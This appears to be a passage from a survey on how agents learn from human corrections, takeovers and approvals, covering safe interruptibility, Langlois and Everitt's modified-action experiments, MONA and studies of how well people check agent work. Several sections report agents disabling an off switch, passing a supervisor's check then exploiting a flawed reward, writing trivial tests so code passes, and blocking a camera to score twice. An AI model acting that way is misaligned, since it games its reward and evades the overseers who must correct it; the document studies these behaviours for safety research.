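Like DROC, some newer systems store corrections as text. *DoubleAgents* (Long, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant for organising seminars that proposes a plan and drafts emails for the user to approve or edit. If a speaker asks to present by video and no rule covers this, the assistant stops and asks the user. The answer becomes a rule, so the assistant can handle the next such request itself. In a two-day study with ten people, participants became more comfortable delegating and relied on the assistant more, but still wanted control over unusual cases. Better plans or growing familiarity with the system could explain these changes.

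Edits can also train the model itself. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) analyses three ways to use them. If the overseer moves the fruit ahead of the cup, the agent can copy the new plan, learn that it is better than the old one, or treat the amount of editing as a penalty. The theory concerns edited text in general, so it could apply to written plans. The survey *Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents* (2026) cites evidence that learning preferences from past edits can reduce how much people edit later.

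An edit immediately produces a pair of plans, one better than the other. A bare veto produces a pair only if the agent proposes another plan for the same task and the overseer accepts it. *PGPO* (2025) shows how to train on such pairs. Let p be a plan and τ the steps that follow it, with w for the better example and l for the worse. The training minimises

−log σ(β · log[π(p_w, τ_w)/π_ref(p_w, τ_w)] − β · log[π(p_l, τ_l)/π_ref(p_l, τ_l)]).

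Here π is the model's probability of producing a plan and its steps, π_ref is the same probability for a fixed reference model, σ is the logistic function, and β sets the strength of the preference. Training makes the better plan and its steps more likely relative to the worse ones.

If an overseer vetoes a plan before it runs, the rejected example has no steps, so the comparison would have to use the plans alone. The model could then learn which plans people reject, but not which approved plans fail in practice. *PGPO* collects new examples through the agent's own exploration, which can provide many more pairs than an overseer could, so it doesn't show whether a few human vetoes and edits, some of them mistaken, would be enough to improve an agent's planning.

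## What agents learn from being overridden or approved

RLIF and Q-OIL deliberately turn takeovers into rewards. But an override can affect learning even without a reward of its own, because it changes the consequences of the agent's choices. An agent that keeps getting stopped in the same place may act as though it won't be stopped again, or it may learn to plan around the person who can stop it.

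### Interruptions that shouldn't count

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that can sort boxes indoors or fetch them from outside. Fetching is more important, so it earns 1 point per box, while sorting earns 0.6. But it rains half the time, and then someone has to shut the robot down and carry it inside, so the trip earns nothing. Ignoring how long each job takes, a trip outside is now worth 0.5 points on average, which gives the robot a reason to stay indoors, even though the person intervened only to keep it dry.

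Orseau and Armstrong call an agent safely interruptible if it learns the behaviour that would be best without further interruptions. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) notes that a designer can make any policy interruptible, but the interruptions may change what the agent later learns.

In Orseau and Armstrong's framework, an interruption temporarily replaces the agent's own actions, so the record looks as if the agent had decided to stop. Interruptions can't be guaranteed from the start, or the agent might never learn where the interrupted action leads, but their probability can rise towards 1 during training. The framework also assumes that the designer has specified the reward correctly.

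### Three learners, one override

*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) extended this work to many other kinds of override. In the standard model of reinforcement learning, the agent always carries out the action its policy chooses. The paper's modified-action Markov decision process adds a rule, P(a | π, s), which gives the probability that the agent carries out action a in state s when its policy is π. The rule can describe a takeover, a blocked action or a damaged motor. Because it can depend on the whole policy, it can also describe an overseer who checks how the agent would behave in other states before letting it continue.

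Suppose the lunch-box robot can carry the yoghurt cup by a short route past a hot stove or by a long route around it. The long route earns 8 points. On the short route, the robot earns 10 if it moves fast and 9 if it moves slowly. The overseer doesn't want it to move fast near the stove and stops 95% of its attempts to do so. When the robot is stopped, it earns 0.

*Q-learning* moves its estimate of an action's value towards

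r + γ · max Q(s′, a′),

which is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best next action, whether or not the agent will get to take it. With no discounting, the short route is worth 10. The robot sets off fast, and the overseer nearly always stops it.

*Sarsa* uses the next action instead of the best one, so its target is r + γ · Q(s′, a′). In the version that Langlois and Everitt call empirical Sarsa, a′ is the action the agent carries out, even if that action is an override. Once on the short route, the robot would still try to move fast, because a fast move earns 10 whenever the overseer allows it. But the short route as a whole is worth only 0.05 × 10 = 0.5, so the robot takes the long one.

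A *direct reward maximiser*, such as an evolution strategy, tries whole policies and keeps those with the highest total reward. It compares rewards of 0.5 for moving fast, 9 for moving slowly and 8 for the long route, so it learns to take the short route slowly.

| Learner | Learned behaviour | Reward with the overseer | Reward without the overseer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Short route, fast | 0.5 | 10 |
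| Empirical Sarsa | Long route | 8 | 8 |
| Direct reward maximiser | Short route, slow | 9 | 9 |

Q-learning ignores the overrides, as safe interruptibility requires. If the reward of 10 is right and the overseer had a temporary reason to step in, this is what the designer wants. But if moving fast near the stove is dangerous, the robot will move fast there as soon as the overseer leaves. An override that doesn't affect learning can't correct a mistake in the reward, so the designer also has to change the reward or train the robot on the correction.

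Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible and that ordinary Sarsa isn't. In their counterexample, the agent can stay where it is, for a total reward of 1.8, or move to a better state, for a total of 2. If the overseer interrupts the agent in the better state at least half the time, moving is worth at most 1.75, so Sarsa learns to stay. The fix is to update Sarsa after an interruption using an action drawn from the agent's own policy instead of the action it carried out. This version, which Langlois and Everitt call virtual Sarsa, ignores overrides as Q-learning does.

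#### When avoiding an override is the wrong lesson

In the stove example, the direct reward maximiser behaves exactly as the overseer would like, but only because slowing down is the way to avoid being stopped that earns the most reward. Langlois and Everitt designed a small problem in which the behaviour the overseer wants no longer earns the most. The agent can do a task in simulation or for real, and the reward has a flaw that the agent can exploit in both. Doing the task properly earns 0 in simulation and 2 for real. Exploiting the flaw earns 1 more in either case. If the agent chooses the real task, a supervisor first simulates its policy. If the policy exploits the flaw in simulation, the supervisor aborts the run and the agent gets a reward of −3. In 10% of runs, the agent ends up in the setting it didn't choose.

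Each algorithm learned the same behaviour in all 100 of its training runs. The average rewards below follow from the rules of the problem:

| Learner | Setting it chose | Behaviour | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, virtual Sarsa | Real | Exploited the flaw in both settings | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploited the flaw in both settings | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategy | Real | Exploited the flaw only in the real task | 2.7 |

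An agent that always did the task properly would average 1.8. Langlois and Everitt consider Q-learning and virtual Sarsa arguably the best of these learners, despite their low rewards, because the supervisor keeps catching them and can see that the reward needs fixing. The evolution strategy learned a policy that passes the check and then exploits the flaw in the reward where doing so has real consequences.

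They also used simplified versions of two small worlds from *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017). In one, the agent has to pass through a corridor where a supervisor may stop it for the rest of the episode, with a probability of 50% in the original version. The agent can detour to press a button that disables the interruption. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa did not press the button, while empirical Sarsa and the evolution strategy learned to press it.

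In the other world, the agent can drink some whisky for a small reward, but many of its later moves are then random. This time Q-learning and virtual Sarsa wrongly drank the whisky, because they ignored its effect on their later actions. The other two avoided it. An agent that ignores every modification therefore leaves the off switch alone but also fails to avoid damage to itself.

By choosing what to record, the designer can sometimes get Q-learning both to avoid the whisky and to ignore overrides. Q-learning will learn to avoid the whisky if the designer logs the move the drunk agent intended and treats the stumble as an effect of the environment. It will still ignore an override that is logged as the agent's own action.

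### Relying on a rescue

An override can also earn the agent more reward than it would get alone. Suppose a rim grip is quicker than a careful one, and earns 10 if the overseer rescues the tipped cup but 0 if nobody does, while a careful grip always earns 9. A direct reward maximiser will choose the rim grip. It also has no reason to learn the rescue, because the overseer always takes over once the cup tips, so nothing the policy proposes in that state affects the reward. When training ends and the overseer leaves, the robot's reward falls from 10 to 0.

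Q-learning may also settle on the rim grip, but it updates the values of the moves the arm actually made, including those the overseer chose. It can therefore learn which moves set the cup upright and make them itself. Empirical Sarsa can do the same. But if the overseer stands the cup up by hand, the rescue isn't one of the robot's actions, and even Q-learning will treat it as something that happens to tipped cups.

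Langlois and Everitt give the example of a supervisor who stops a self-driving car from leaving the road during training but won't be there afterwards. A robot trained with neural networks may also learn that rescues lead to rewards before it can perform one itself, which is probably one reason HIL-SERL advises against long takeovers. Success rates from supervised runs can hide the problem, so a designer has to test the policy without supervision, as UniIntervene++ does at regular intervals.

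### Rewards for outcomes and for steps

Whether an agent is graded on outcomes or on steps also affects its incentives. With outcome rewards, the agent can reach the result by any method. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey of how models exploit flawed rewards, describes agents that call a search tool because the procedure requires it and then guess the answer without using the results.

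The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) points out that rewarding each step constrains the agent more but also creates more rewards to exploit. One problem is that reinforcement learning normally adds rewards up. If a solution has three steps that score 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2, its total is 2.0. If the model adds five trivial steps that score 0.9 each, the total rises to 6.5, even though the bad step is still there.

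The survey reports that valuing a solution by its lowest remaining step score, instead of the sum, substantially reduces this kind of exploitation. In the example, the lowest score stays at 0.2 no matter how many steps the model adds. Nath and colleagues found that the lowest score was a poor way to choose among finished runs, but their agent wasn't being trained on the scores, so it wasn't rewarded for adding unnecessary steps.

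Even with accurate step scores, later rewards normally reinforce earlier steps. This is how a robot can learn that a bad grip leads to a tipped cup, but an agent can also learn in this way to take harmless-looking steps that make a later reward easier to get.

### MONA

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose cutting this connection. MONA stands for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval. Whereas ordinary reinforcement learning also counts all the later rewards, MONA chooses the action at step t to maximise only

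r_I(s_t, a_t) + r_A(s_t, a_t).

Here r_I is the immediate reward, and r_A is the overseer's approval, an estimate of how much the action will help later. Training is short-sighted, but the agent can still learn long plans if the overseer approves each step based on where it leads.

MONA is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent gets a high reward for unwanted behaviour by combining two or more steps that wouldn't have been enough separately. Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent has no incentive to influence any state or reward after the current step. It still has an incentive to influence the current approval, for example by making an action look more useful than it is.

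This resembles the way Q-learning ignores overrides. Both methods remove an incentive by leaving something out of the quantity the agent learns to maximise, so the overseer doesn't have to detect every attempt to exploit it.

#### Writing tests and then code

In one experiment, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another copy of the model scored the tests for validity and correctness, but not for how much of the problem they covered. The code's reward depended mainly on the share of these tests the code passed. This reward counted ten times as much as the reward for the tests.

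Suppose a thorough set of tests and a trivial one both get full marks for correctness, worth 0.1 after weighting. The code passes 60% of the thorough tests and all of the trivial ones. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the total rewards are 0.7 and 1.1, so training favours trivial tests. Under MONA, the test-writing step earns 0.1 either way, so the model has no incentive to write trivial tests, but it also gets no extra reward for thorough ones.

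The results fit this reasoning. After about 500 training steps, the model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning typically wrote the same trivial test ten times. For a sorting problem, its test used a list already in order, and its code returned the list unchanged. The model trained with MONA called Python's sorting function instead. Across ten training runs per method, ordinary training produced higher measured rewards, but MONA's code did better on separate, high-quality tests.

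Both methods used the same step feedback and differed only in how far back a reward could reinforce earlier steps. Process supervision therefore doesn't prevent multi-step reward hacking if the learner still maximises total reward over the episode.

#### Blocking the camera

The other main test used a four-by-four grid with two boxes and a hole. The agent earned 1 point for each box it pushed into the hole, minus 0.01 per move. A camera ended the episode when it detected a box going in, so the agent was supposed to deliver only one. But the agent could push a box in front of the camera, then deliver both.

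Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, gives the figures from the data that Farquhar and colleagues released:

| Training | Blocked the camera and scored twice | Delivered one box as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA | 0.0% | 99.9% |

In another test, the agent started with a policy that always blocked the camera. MONA trained this out in about as many steps as it took to teach the intended behaviour from scratch. So MONA does more than keep the agent from discovering this behaviour.

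The overseer in these tests was close to ideal, because the approval came from the value function of a policy that already did the task as intended. When Farquhar and colleagues added random errors to the approval, the agent had to optimise over more than one step to do well. Even with large errors, some horizons gave good performance without reward hacking, but longer ones made the agent more likely to block the camera.

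### What MONA costs

A MONA agent can learn a long-term strategy only if the overseer recognises that its steps are useful. In the lunch-box run, the overseer approves the rim grip at move 38 because it looks fine. Ordinary reinforcement learning could trace the tipped cup at move 44 back to the grip, but MONA can't, because the tipping happens several steps later. The robot will keep gripping the rim until the overseer learns to disapprove of it.

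Good strategies can be lost in the same way. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 by the Go program AlphaGo in its second game against Lee Sedol, which baffled top players at first but turned out to be brilliant. MONA would probably not have learned it. If the approval measures how well an expert would do from the next state, MONA's policy is guaranteed to do at least as well as the expert, but ordinary reinforcement learning can do better still. In 2025, Farquhar and colleagues didn't recommend MONA for the systems of the time, because developers could probably still detect and fix reward hacking before it did catastrophic harm.

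#### Choosing the size of a step

MONA doesn't prevent reward hacking within a single step. In the programming task, the model could still hard-code the expected answer to each test. Farquhar and colleagues argue that such tricks are often easier to detect, provided the step is small enough to judge. They recommend using the largest step that people can evaluate accurately.

For the lunch box, this might be a whole subgoal. If the designer treats moves 26 to 50 as one step, the bad grip and the tipped cup both fall within it, so the robot can learn from the accident even if the overseer doesn't know what caused it. But the robot may also learn any trick that fits into those 25 moves.

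A designer can also keep the steps small and optimise over several of them. This usually makes the agent more capable and reward hacking more likely, but not always. Farquhar and colleagues construct a problem in which an agent that optimises one step at a time scores 91 points and one that looks two steps ahead scores −91. A short-sighted agent could stumble on a multi-step reward hack, so MONA removes the incentive for such hacks but does not rule them out.

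#### Where the approval comes from

The original problem can return when far-sighted approval is based on letting the run continue and seeing what happens. Farquhar and colleagues tested this on a task in which a model summarised a loan application and then accepted or rejected it, and wasn't supposed to take the applicant's nationality into account. The model's decisions came to depend on nationality with ordinary reinforcement learning, but not with MONA. The dependence returned when the approval for a summary came from letting a fixed copy of the model make the decision and scoring the result.

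The approval therefore has to reflect whether a step seems sensible to the overseer, not how well it turned out. This rules out step labels based on sampled endings, such as those in *Math-Shepherd*. The safest option is for overseers to ask whether the step would help them finish the task themselves, but this limits the agent to plans the overseers could carry out. Farquhar and colleagues expect it will often be better for overseers to ask how useful the step would be if the agent continued, without seeing what the agent does next.

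People can't approve every step of a long training run, so a practical system would probably need a model that predicts their approval. Heath tested this in the camera world. Two classifiers estimated how likely each action was to belong to intended behaviour and to reward hacking, and the difference between the estimates replaced human approval. In the best run, the agent never blocked the camera to score twice, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time.

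Heath trained these agents for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and mostly ran each setting only once. An agent that fails at nearly everything has little chance to exploit the reward, so the absence of reward hacking may reflect poor learning more than good oversight. Longer training could make the agent more competent or teach it to exploit errors in the classifiers.

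## Overseer effort, and studies that compare or combine units

Most comparisons of feedback count labels, takeovers or runs instead of measuring the overseer's time. Ten ratings then count as ten times as much work as one takeover, even if the ratings took a minute in total and the overseer watched the robot for an hour before taking over.

A fuller count of the overseer's effort would include:

- watching the agent in case something goes wrong
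- inspecting a result, a recording or a plan before judging it
- giving the signal itself, for example by steering the arm or pressing a button
- switching attention from other work and back again
- resetting the task after a run.

### How prices change the ranking

Suppose an overseer could teach the lunch-box robot a better grip with 20 corrections of single moves, 20 takeovers, or 100 pass/fail ratings. Each run takes 100 seconds, at one second per move. These numbers and the ones below are invented.

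To correct a move, the overseer spends 25 seconds finding the bad grip in a recording and 5 seconds showing the right one. For a takeover, they watch for 46 seconds and steer for 4 seconds. To rate a run, they look into the box for 4 seconds and take 1 second to press a button. If the robot can't reset the box, a person does it in 30 seconds.

| Feedback | Robot resets the box | Person resets the box | Robot resets the box, and a person watches every run anyway |
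|---|---|---|---|
| 20 corrections | 600 s | 1,200 s | 600 s |
| 20 takeovers | 1,000 s | 1,600 s | 80 s |
| 100 ratings | 500 s | 3,500 s | 100 s |

The last column applies when someone has to watch for safety anyway, so it includes only the extra time the feedback takes. Ratings take the least time in the first column, corrections in the second and takeovers in the third. The table leaves out plan vetoes because an agent can't learn a grip from them.

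The robot could also call for help, which would let the overseer do other work during the run. With these figures, calling saves time only if an interruption takes up less of the overseer's time than the 46 seconds of watching it replaces. The price ratio in Li and Zhang's analysis of STAGGER combines all such demands in one number, so a designer would have to recalculate it for each robot and workplace.

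### Measured effort in robotics

*LazyDAgger* (2021) measures the burden on an overseer with a simple formula:

burden = time per switch × number of switches + number of overseer actions.

Ten takeovers of two actions each and two takeovers of ten actions each both require 20 actions. If the switching for each takeover takes as long as five actions, the total burden is 70 actions for the short takeovers and 30 for the long ones.

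The LazyDAgger algorithm extends SafeDAgger, in which software hands control to the overseer when it predicts that the robot's action will differ too much from the overseer's. LazyDAgger leaves the overseer in control for longer after each handover. On three simulated tasks, with a program as the overseer, it reduced the number of switches by 79%, 56% and 46%.

A person then supervised a real robot handling fabric. LazyDAgger required 21 switches and 43 overseer actions, while SafeDAgger required 53 switches and 34 actions. Counting only actions, LazyDAgger was more work for the overseer. By the formula, which also counts switches, it was less work if a switch took more than about 0.28 times as long as an action, which seems very likely for a person. Its policy also succeeded in 8 of 10 trials, compared with 2 of 10 for SafeDAgger.

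#### Fewer takeovers over four rounds

*I3L* (Ai, Luey and colleagues, 2026) measured takeovers on eight tasks, including four household tasks for a robot with two arms, a torso and a wheeled base. On the real robots, the operator used small motorised arms that followed the policy's movements, and took control by touching a grip. The policies learned with HG-DAgger in four rounds of 25 episodes per task.

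From the first round to the last, the number of takeovers per episode fell by 63.4% and the total time under human control fell by 72.0%. The time fell mostly because there were fewer takeovers, since the average takeover became only about a quarter shorter. The counts exclude takeovers of less than half a second.

The final policies succeeded in 93.9% of attempts on average. Policies trained on 100 additional full demonstrations instead of 100 episodes with takeovers succeeded in 58.3%. This comparison holds the number of episodes fixed. Ai and colleagues point out that they measured only the time operators spent in control, although the operators also had to watch the rest of each episode.

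Both sides of the comparison may still have used about the same amount of human time. The four household tasks took 83 seconds on average. If watching is as much work as steering, an episode of that length takes the operator the same effort whether they demonstrate all of it or take over for part of it. If watching is easier, takeovers have a further advantage. The four rounds do require more waiting, because retraining the household robot's policy took about seven hours on eight GPUs each time.

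On the two simulated tasks, a person decided when to intervene but a program made the corrections, so those results are weak evidence of how much effort steering takes. Effort also varied between people. In a separate study of hanging a mug on a rack, one operator controlled the robot for 34.6% of the first round, and two others for about 16%. All three had reduced their overall share of control by the end of the third round.

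### How well people check an agent's work

Checking the work of a software agent can take minutes, and people often get it wrong. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments on this with Magentic-UI, an agent that can use a web browser. Each experiment had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

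In the first experiment, participants gave the agent tasks and supervised it. One task was to calculate how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it, and only three participants noticed.

The second experiment tested different ways of presenting a finished run. Participants judged whether the agent's answer was right using a flowchart of its actions, a short text with links to evidence, or a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions.

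| Display | Correct judgements of wrong answers | Correct judgements of right answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Text with evidence | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Requirements and assumptions | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

The tasks differed between displays, so the comparison is rough. But participants who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process seemed reasonable. A display that emphasises the process may therefore make errors within a step harder to notice.

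The last experiment compared Magentic-UI's usual record of actions with a new display that linked requirements and assumptions to the evidence. Participants judged 77.1% of answers correctly with the new display, compared with 72.9% with the usual one. They also caught errors faster with the new display, in 230 seconds instead of 271, but were more confident when they missed an error, with an average rating of 4.8 out of 7 instead of 3.6.

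The new display saved some time, but the reported averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either display. The small gain in accuracy came from two right answers that participants rejected with the old display.

#### Confidence and silent defects

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested 36 people who each supervised a coding agent on six short Python tasks. The agent's code was correct, visibly broken or silently defective. Silently defective code passed the checks participants had to run before submitting it, but violated one of the task's requirements. Participants knew the checks covered only basic functions.

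They fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 cases (39%), with rates from 8% to 75% depending on the task. Their average confidence was only slightly higher when they fixed the defect than when they didn't, at 4.30 versus 4.12 out of 5 in the first round and 4.22 versus 3.94 in the second. They rated their confidence 4 or 5 in 34 of the 43 cases where the defect remained.

Nearly everyone made some extra effort to check the code, so carelessness can't be the whole explanation. Dissanayake and colleagues traced where the checking broke down:

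| What participants did | Cases (out of 71) |
|---|---|
| Went beyond the required checks | 65 |
| Tested or examined a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect from that evidence | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two other defects without testing a specific risk. In one task, the program had to calculate a bill, but the agent's code ignored refunds. A test with a charge and an equal refund would expose this, because the total should be zero, but rerunning the example or testing a cancelled charge would not.

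Participants who fixed a defect spent 10.8 minutes on the task, compared with 5.8 minutes for those who missed it. Some of the extra time was probably spent on the repair, so the difference doesn't by itself show that slower checking works better. Programming skill helped, with the six beginners fixing 17% of their silent defects and the seven advanced programmers fixing 57%.

### What missed errors would do to training

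Neither group of researchers trained an agent on people's judgements, but their results suggest what would happen if someone did. Suppose half of an agent's programs contain a silent defect, and overseers approve all the correct programs and catch 39% of the defective ones. Out of 100 programs, they would approve 50 correct ones and about 30 defective ones, so about 38% of the approved examples would teach the agent a defect.

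Reinforcement learning could make this worse, because it would favour the kinds of defect that people miss. Suppose an agent can either try to meet an awkward requirement, failing visibly in 20% of attempts, or ignore it and pass every basic check. If overseers catch the omission 8% of the time, as on the hardest coding task, the agent gets approval 92% of the time when it ignores the requirement and 80% when it tries to meet it.

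Asking overseers how sure they are wouldn't help much. In the coding study, discarding every judgement with a confidence of 3 or less would have removed at most 9 of the 43 misses. Professional labellers may do better than these participants, who were trying to finish a task and didn't know anyone might train on their decisions.

Smaller units don't necessarily solve the problem, because someone still has to find the bad step. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, analysed 95 failed runs by teams of language-model agents. The original fault typically appeared 18% of the way through a run, and the median gap between it and the visible failure was 67% of the run. An overseer who starts at the failure and reads backwards may therefore have to go through most of the record.

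Human labellers had already marked the decisive step in 88 of these runs. In 37 of them, the fault that Wang and colleagues identified came earlier. A language model made the new annotations, so some of them may be wrong, but the human labels also mark something different. They mark the step whose correction would have prevented the failure, while the new ones mark the earliest fault that led to it. In the lunch-box run, the earliest fault is the grip at move 38, but an overseer might reasonably call move 43 the decisive step if the robot could still have put the cup down safely then. Labellers need to know which kind of step to mark, or they will choose different steps even when nobody has made a mistake.

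### Correcting what is easy and marking the rest

Some methods let the overseer switch between units as the situation requires. Chisari, Welschehold and colleagues (2022), in *Correct Me if I am Wrong*, introduced CEILing, which combines corrections with good/bad marks. It starts by training a policy on ten demonstrations for two minutes. The robot then acts while a teacher watches with a gamepad, and every step gets a weight q:

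- If the teacher does nothing, q = 1.
- If the robot goes wrong and the teacher can easily fix it, they adjust its movement, and the corrected steps get q = α.
- If the robot goes wrong and a correction would be difficult, the teacher presses a button. All steps get q = 0 until the teacher presses it again.

The policy learns by minimising −q · log π(a|s), which is behaviour cloning with weighted examples. The weight α is the number of uncorrected steps divided by the number of corrected ones. With 900 uncorrected steps and 100 corrected ones, α = 9, so the two groups have equal influence if none of the steps are marked bad.

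The button makes the teacher's job easier, because marking a bad stretch takes two presses and no skill at steering. But a weight of 0 only removes those steps from the examples, whereas a negative mark in COACH makes the bad actions less likely.

A late mark causes another problem. If the overseer presses the button at move 46 of the lunch-box run, moves 44 to 46 and the bad grip at move 38 have already received a weight of 1. The robot will copy the grip as though the overseer had approved it. CEILing could reduce this risk by removing a few steps before each mark, as Sirius does before each takeover.

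Results from *I3L* suggest that excluding bad stretches can be important. Ai and colleagues trained a simulated robot to put strawberries in a bowl. It succeeded in 10.8% of attempts when trained on everything from the correction episodes, including its own unapproved steps, and in 92.8% when trained on demonstrations and corrections alone. But on a task with a fridge and a radio, the figures were 88% and 90%, respectively. A teacher who marks bad stretches could, in principle, keep the robot's useful steps and discard the harmful ones.

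People gave the feedback for CEILing in a study with 12 participants on four simulated tasks and in tests with a real robot. The robot learned tasks from camera images in less than an hour of training.

### One reward from three kinds of feedback

Mehta and Losey (2022), in *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, combined these three units by turning each into comparisons. Jeon and colleagues had a similar idea, but Mehta and Losey's robot doesn't need a list of relevant features, because a neural network learns the reward from scratch.

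The robot first creates alternatives by smoothly distorting the movement the person showed it. It then learns a reward from these comparisons:

- A demonstration should score higher than distorted versions of it.
- A corrected segment should score higher than the robot's original segment and than distorted versions of the correction.
- The run that the person prefers should score higher than the other one.

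Each comparison uses the Bradley–Terry formula, and training adds up the losses from all three kinds. The robot then plans the movement with the highest learned reward. For example, if the overseer guides the yoghurt cup into the box at a low height, the robot compares this path with slightly higher and more crooked ones that nobody demonstrated. This gives it many comparisons from one demonstration but assumes that every distorted path is worse, which may be false if the overseer's own movement is clumsy.

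In a test with simulated people, a robot arm learned from six interactions to carry coffee close to a table or around a laptop. It moved better after two demonstrations, two corrections and two preferences than after six interactions of one kind or three each of two kinds. The learning method was the same in every condition, so the advantage came from the mixture or the order of the feedback.

Corrections alone did better than demonstrations or preferences alone, and timing may explain some of this result. When the simulated people gave only demonstrations, they gave them all before the robot updated its reward. They gave corrections one at a time, so each could address what the robot still got wrong.

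Fifteen people then taught a real robot arm with Mehta and Losey's method and three others, again with six interactions each. The combined method learned more accurately than two of the others on all three tasks, and than the third on one task. But the other methods also used different learning algorithms, so this study doesn't isolate the effect of combining units. Two of the other methods allowed corrections, but after two demonstrations the robot was still so far from the right movement that participants kept demonstrating. Corrections evidently become useful only when the robot is already roughly right. The survey showed no significant difference in how much participants liked giving several kinds of feedback.

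#### Six interactions can take different amounts of time

If a movement takes 20 seconds, so does a demonstration, and so does a correction in which the overseer watches the whole movement and adjusts part of it. A preference takes 40 seconds because the overseer has to watch two movements. Six demonstrations or six corrections then take 120 seconds, the mixture takes 160, and six preferences take 240. An overseer could therefore give eight demonstrations in the time the mixture takes.

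Neither *I3L* nor Mehta and Losey's experiments fixed the total human time, and Tang and Zhi's takeover study reported only the additional time in control. A direct test would give every overseer the same amount of time, such as an hour, and count everything they do in it. Each group would use one unit or a mixture, and the researchers would then test the robots without supervision. They would also have to report robot time if the robots needed different amounts of practice, because a method could save an hour of human work by requiring a hundred hours of unattended runs.

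### Choosing the next unit

An algorithm can also choose which unit to ask for. A natural rule is to pick the question u with the highest ratio

I(θ; answer to u) / cost(u),

where θ stands for whatever the robot wants to learn, such as the weights of a reward. The information gain, I, measures how much the answer is expected to reduce the robot's uncertainty about θ.

Mehta and Losey use information gain to choose which two movements to show a person. Their robot trains three reward models on the same feedback. Suppose two of the models give a 99% probability that the person will prefer the first movement, and the third gives a 99% probability that they will prefer the second. The person's answer would provide about 0.84 bits of information, because it would show which models are wrong. If all three models give each movement a 50% chance, the answer would provide no information, since it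 would not favour one model over another. Choosing pairs this way also avoids some of the close ones that people find hard to judge.

Their rule has no cost term, so it can choose the best preference question but can't weigh a preference against a correction. ThriftyDAgger, Hoque and colleagues' method for working within a budget of takeovers, determines when to request a takeover but not whether another unit would be better. INQUIRE, an algorithm from Fitzgerald and colleagues (2022), chooses between demonstrations, corrections, preferences and good/bad marks. It compares them by expected information, and the designer can give each kind its own cost. Its tests used simulated teachers, so they don't show whether the estimates of information and cost would be accurate for people.

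#### What the rule has to know about human error

Suppose the lunch-box robot has two yes/no questions, and a reliable answer to either would be worth 1 bit. It could ask whether the cup ended up well placed, which takes the overseer 5 seconds to check, or whether the grip at move 38 was right, which takes 2 seconds. If the overseer is wrong about the cup 5% of the time and about the grip 30% of the time, the answers are worth only 0.71 and 0.12 bits:

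| Question | Time | Information per second, with real error rates | Information per second, assuming 5% errors for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the cup well placed? | 5 s | 0.14 bits | 0.14 bits |
| Was the grip right? | 2 s | 0.06 bits | 0.36 bits |

A robot that uses the right error rates should ask about the cup. If it assumes that people judge the cup and the grip equally well, it will ask about the grip, learn less than half as much per second, and treat the answers as more reliable than they are.

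The coding study shows that the robot can't get the error rates by asking people how confident they are. A designer could instead mix in cases with known answers, as Dissanayake and colleagues did with their defects, but this also takes time. To estimate a detection rate of about 40% to within 10 percentage points, with 95% confidence, the designer needs about 92 independent cases. At the coding study's average of almost 8 minutes per silent defect, that is about 12 hours of checking for one kind of task. Detection ranged from 8% to 75% between tasks, so a single average could still be badly wrong for another task.

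Overseers' error rates can also change during a session. In the coding study, participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when they had seen a correct program in between. Only six people contributed to the second figure, so the effect is uncertain. If it is real, an overseer's judgement becomes less reliable as the agent starts to do well, and an algorithm that measured the error rate early in training would overestimate how reliable later approvals are.

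A second answer from the same person may add little information, however easy it is to get, because they could miss the same defect for the same reason. CEILing lets the teacher choose between a correction and a mark, which avoids having to estimate any of this. Teachers know better than the robot how hard a correction would be, but they can't see what the robot is unsure about, so they may spend their effort on things it has already learned.
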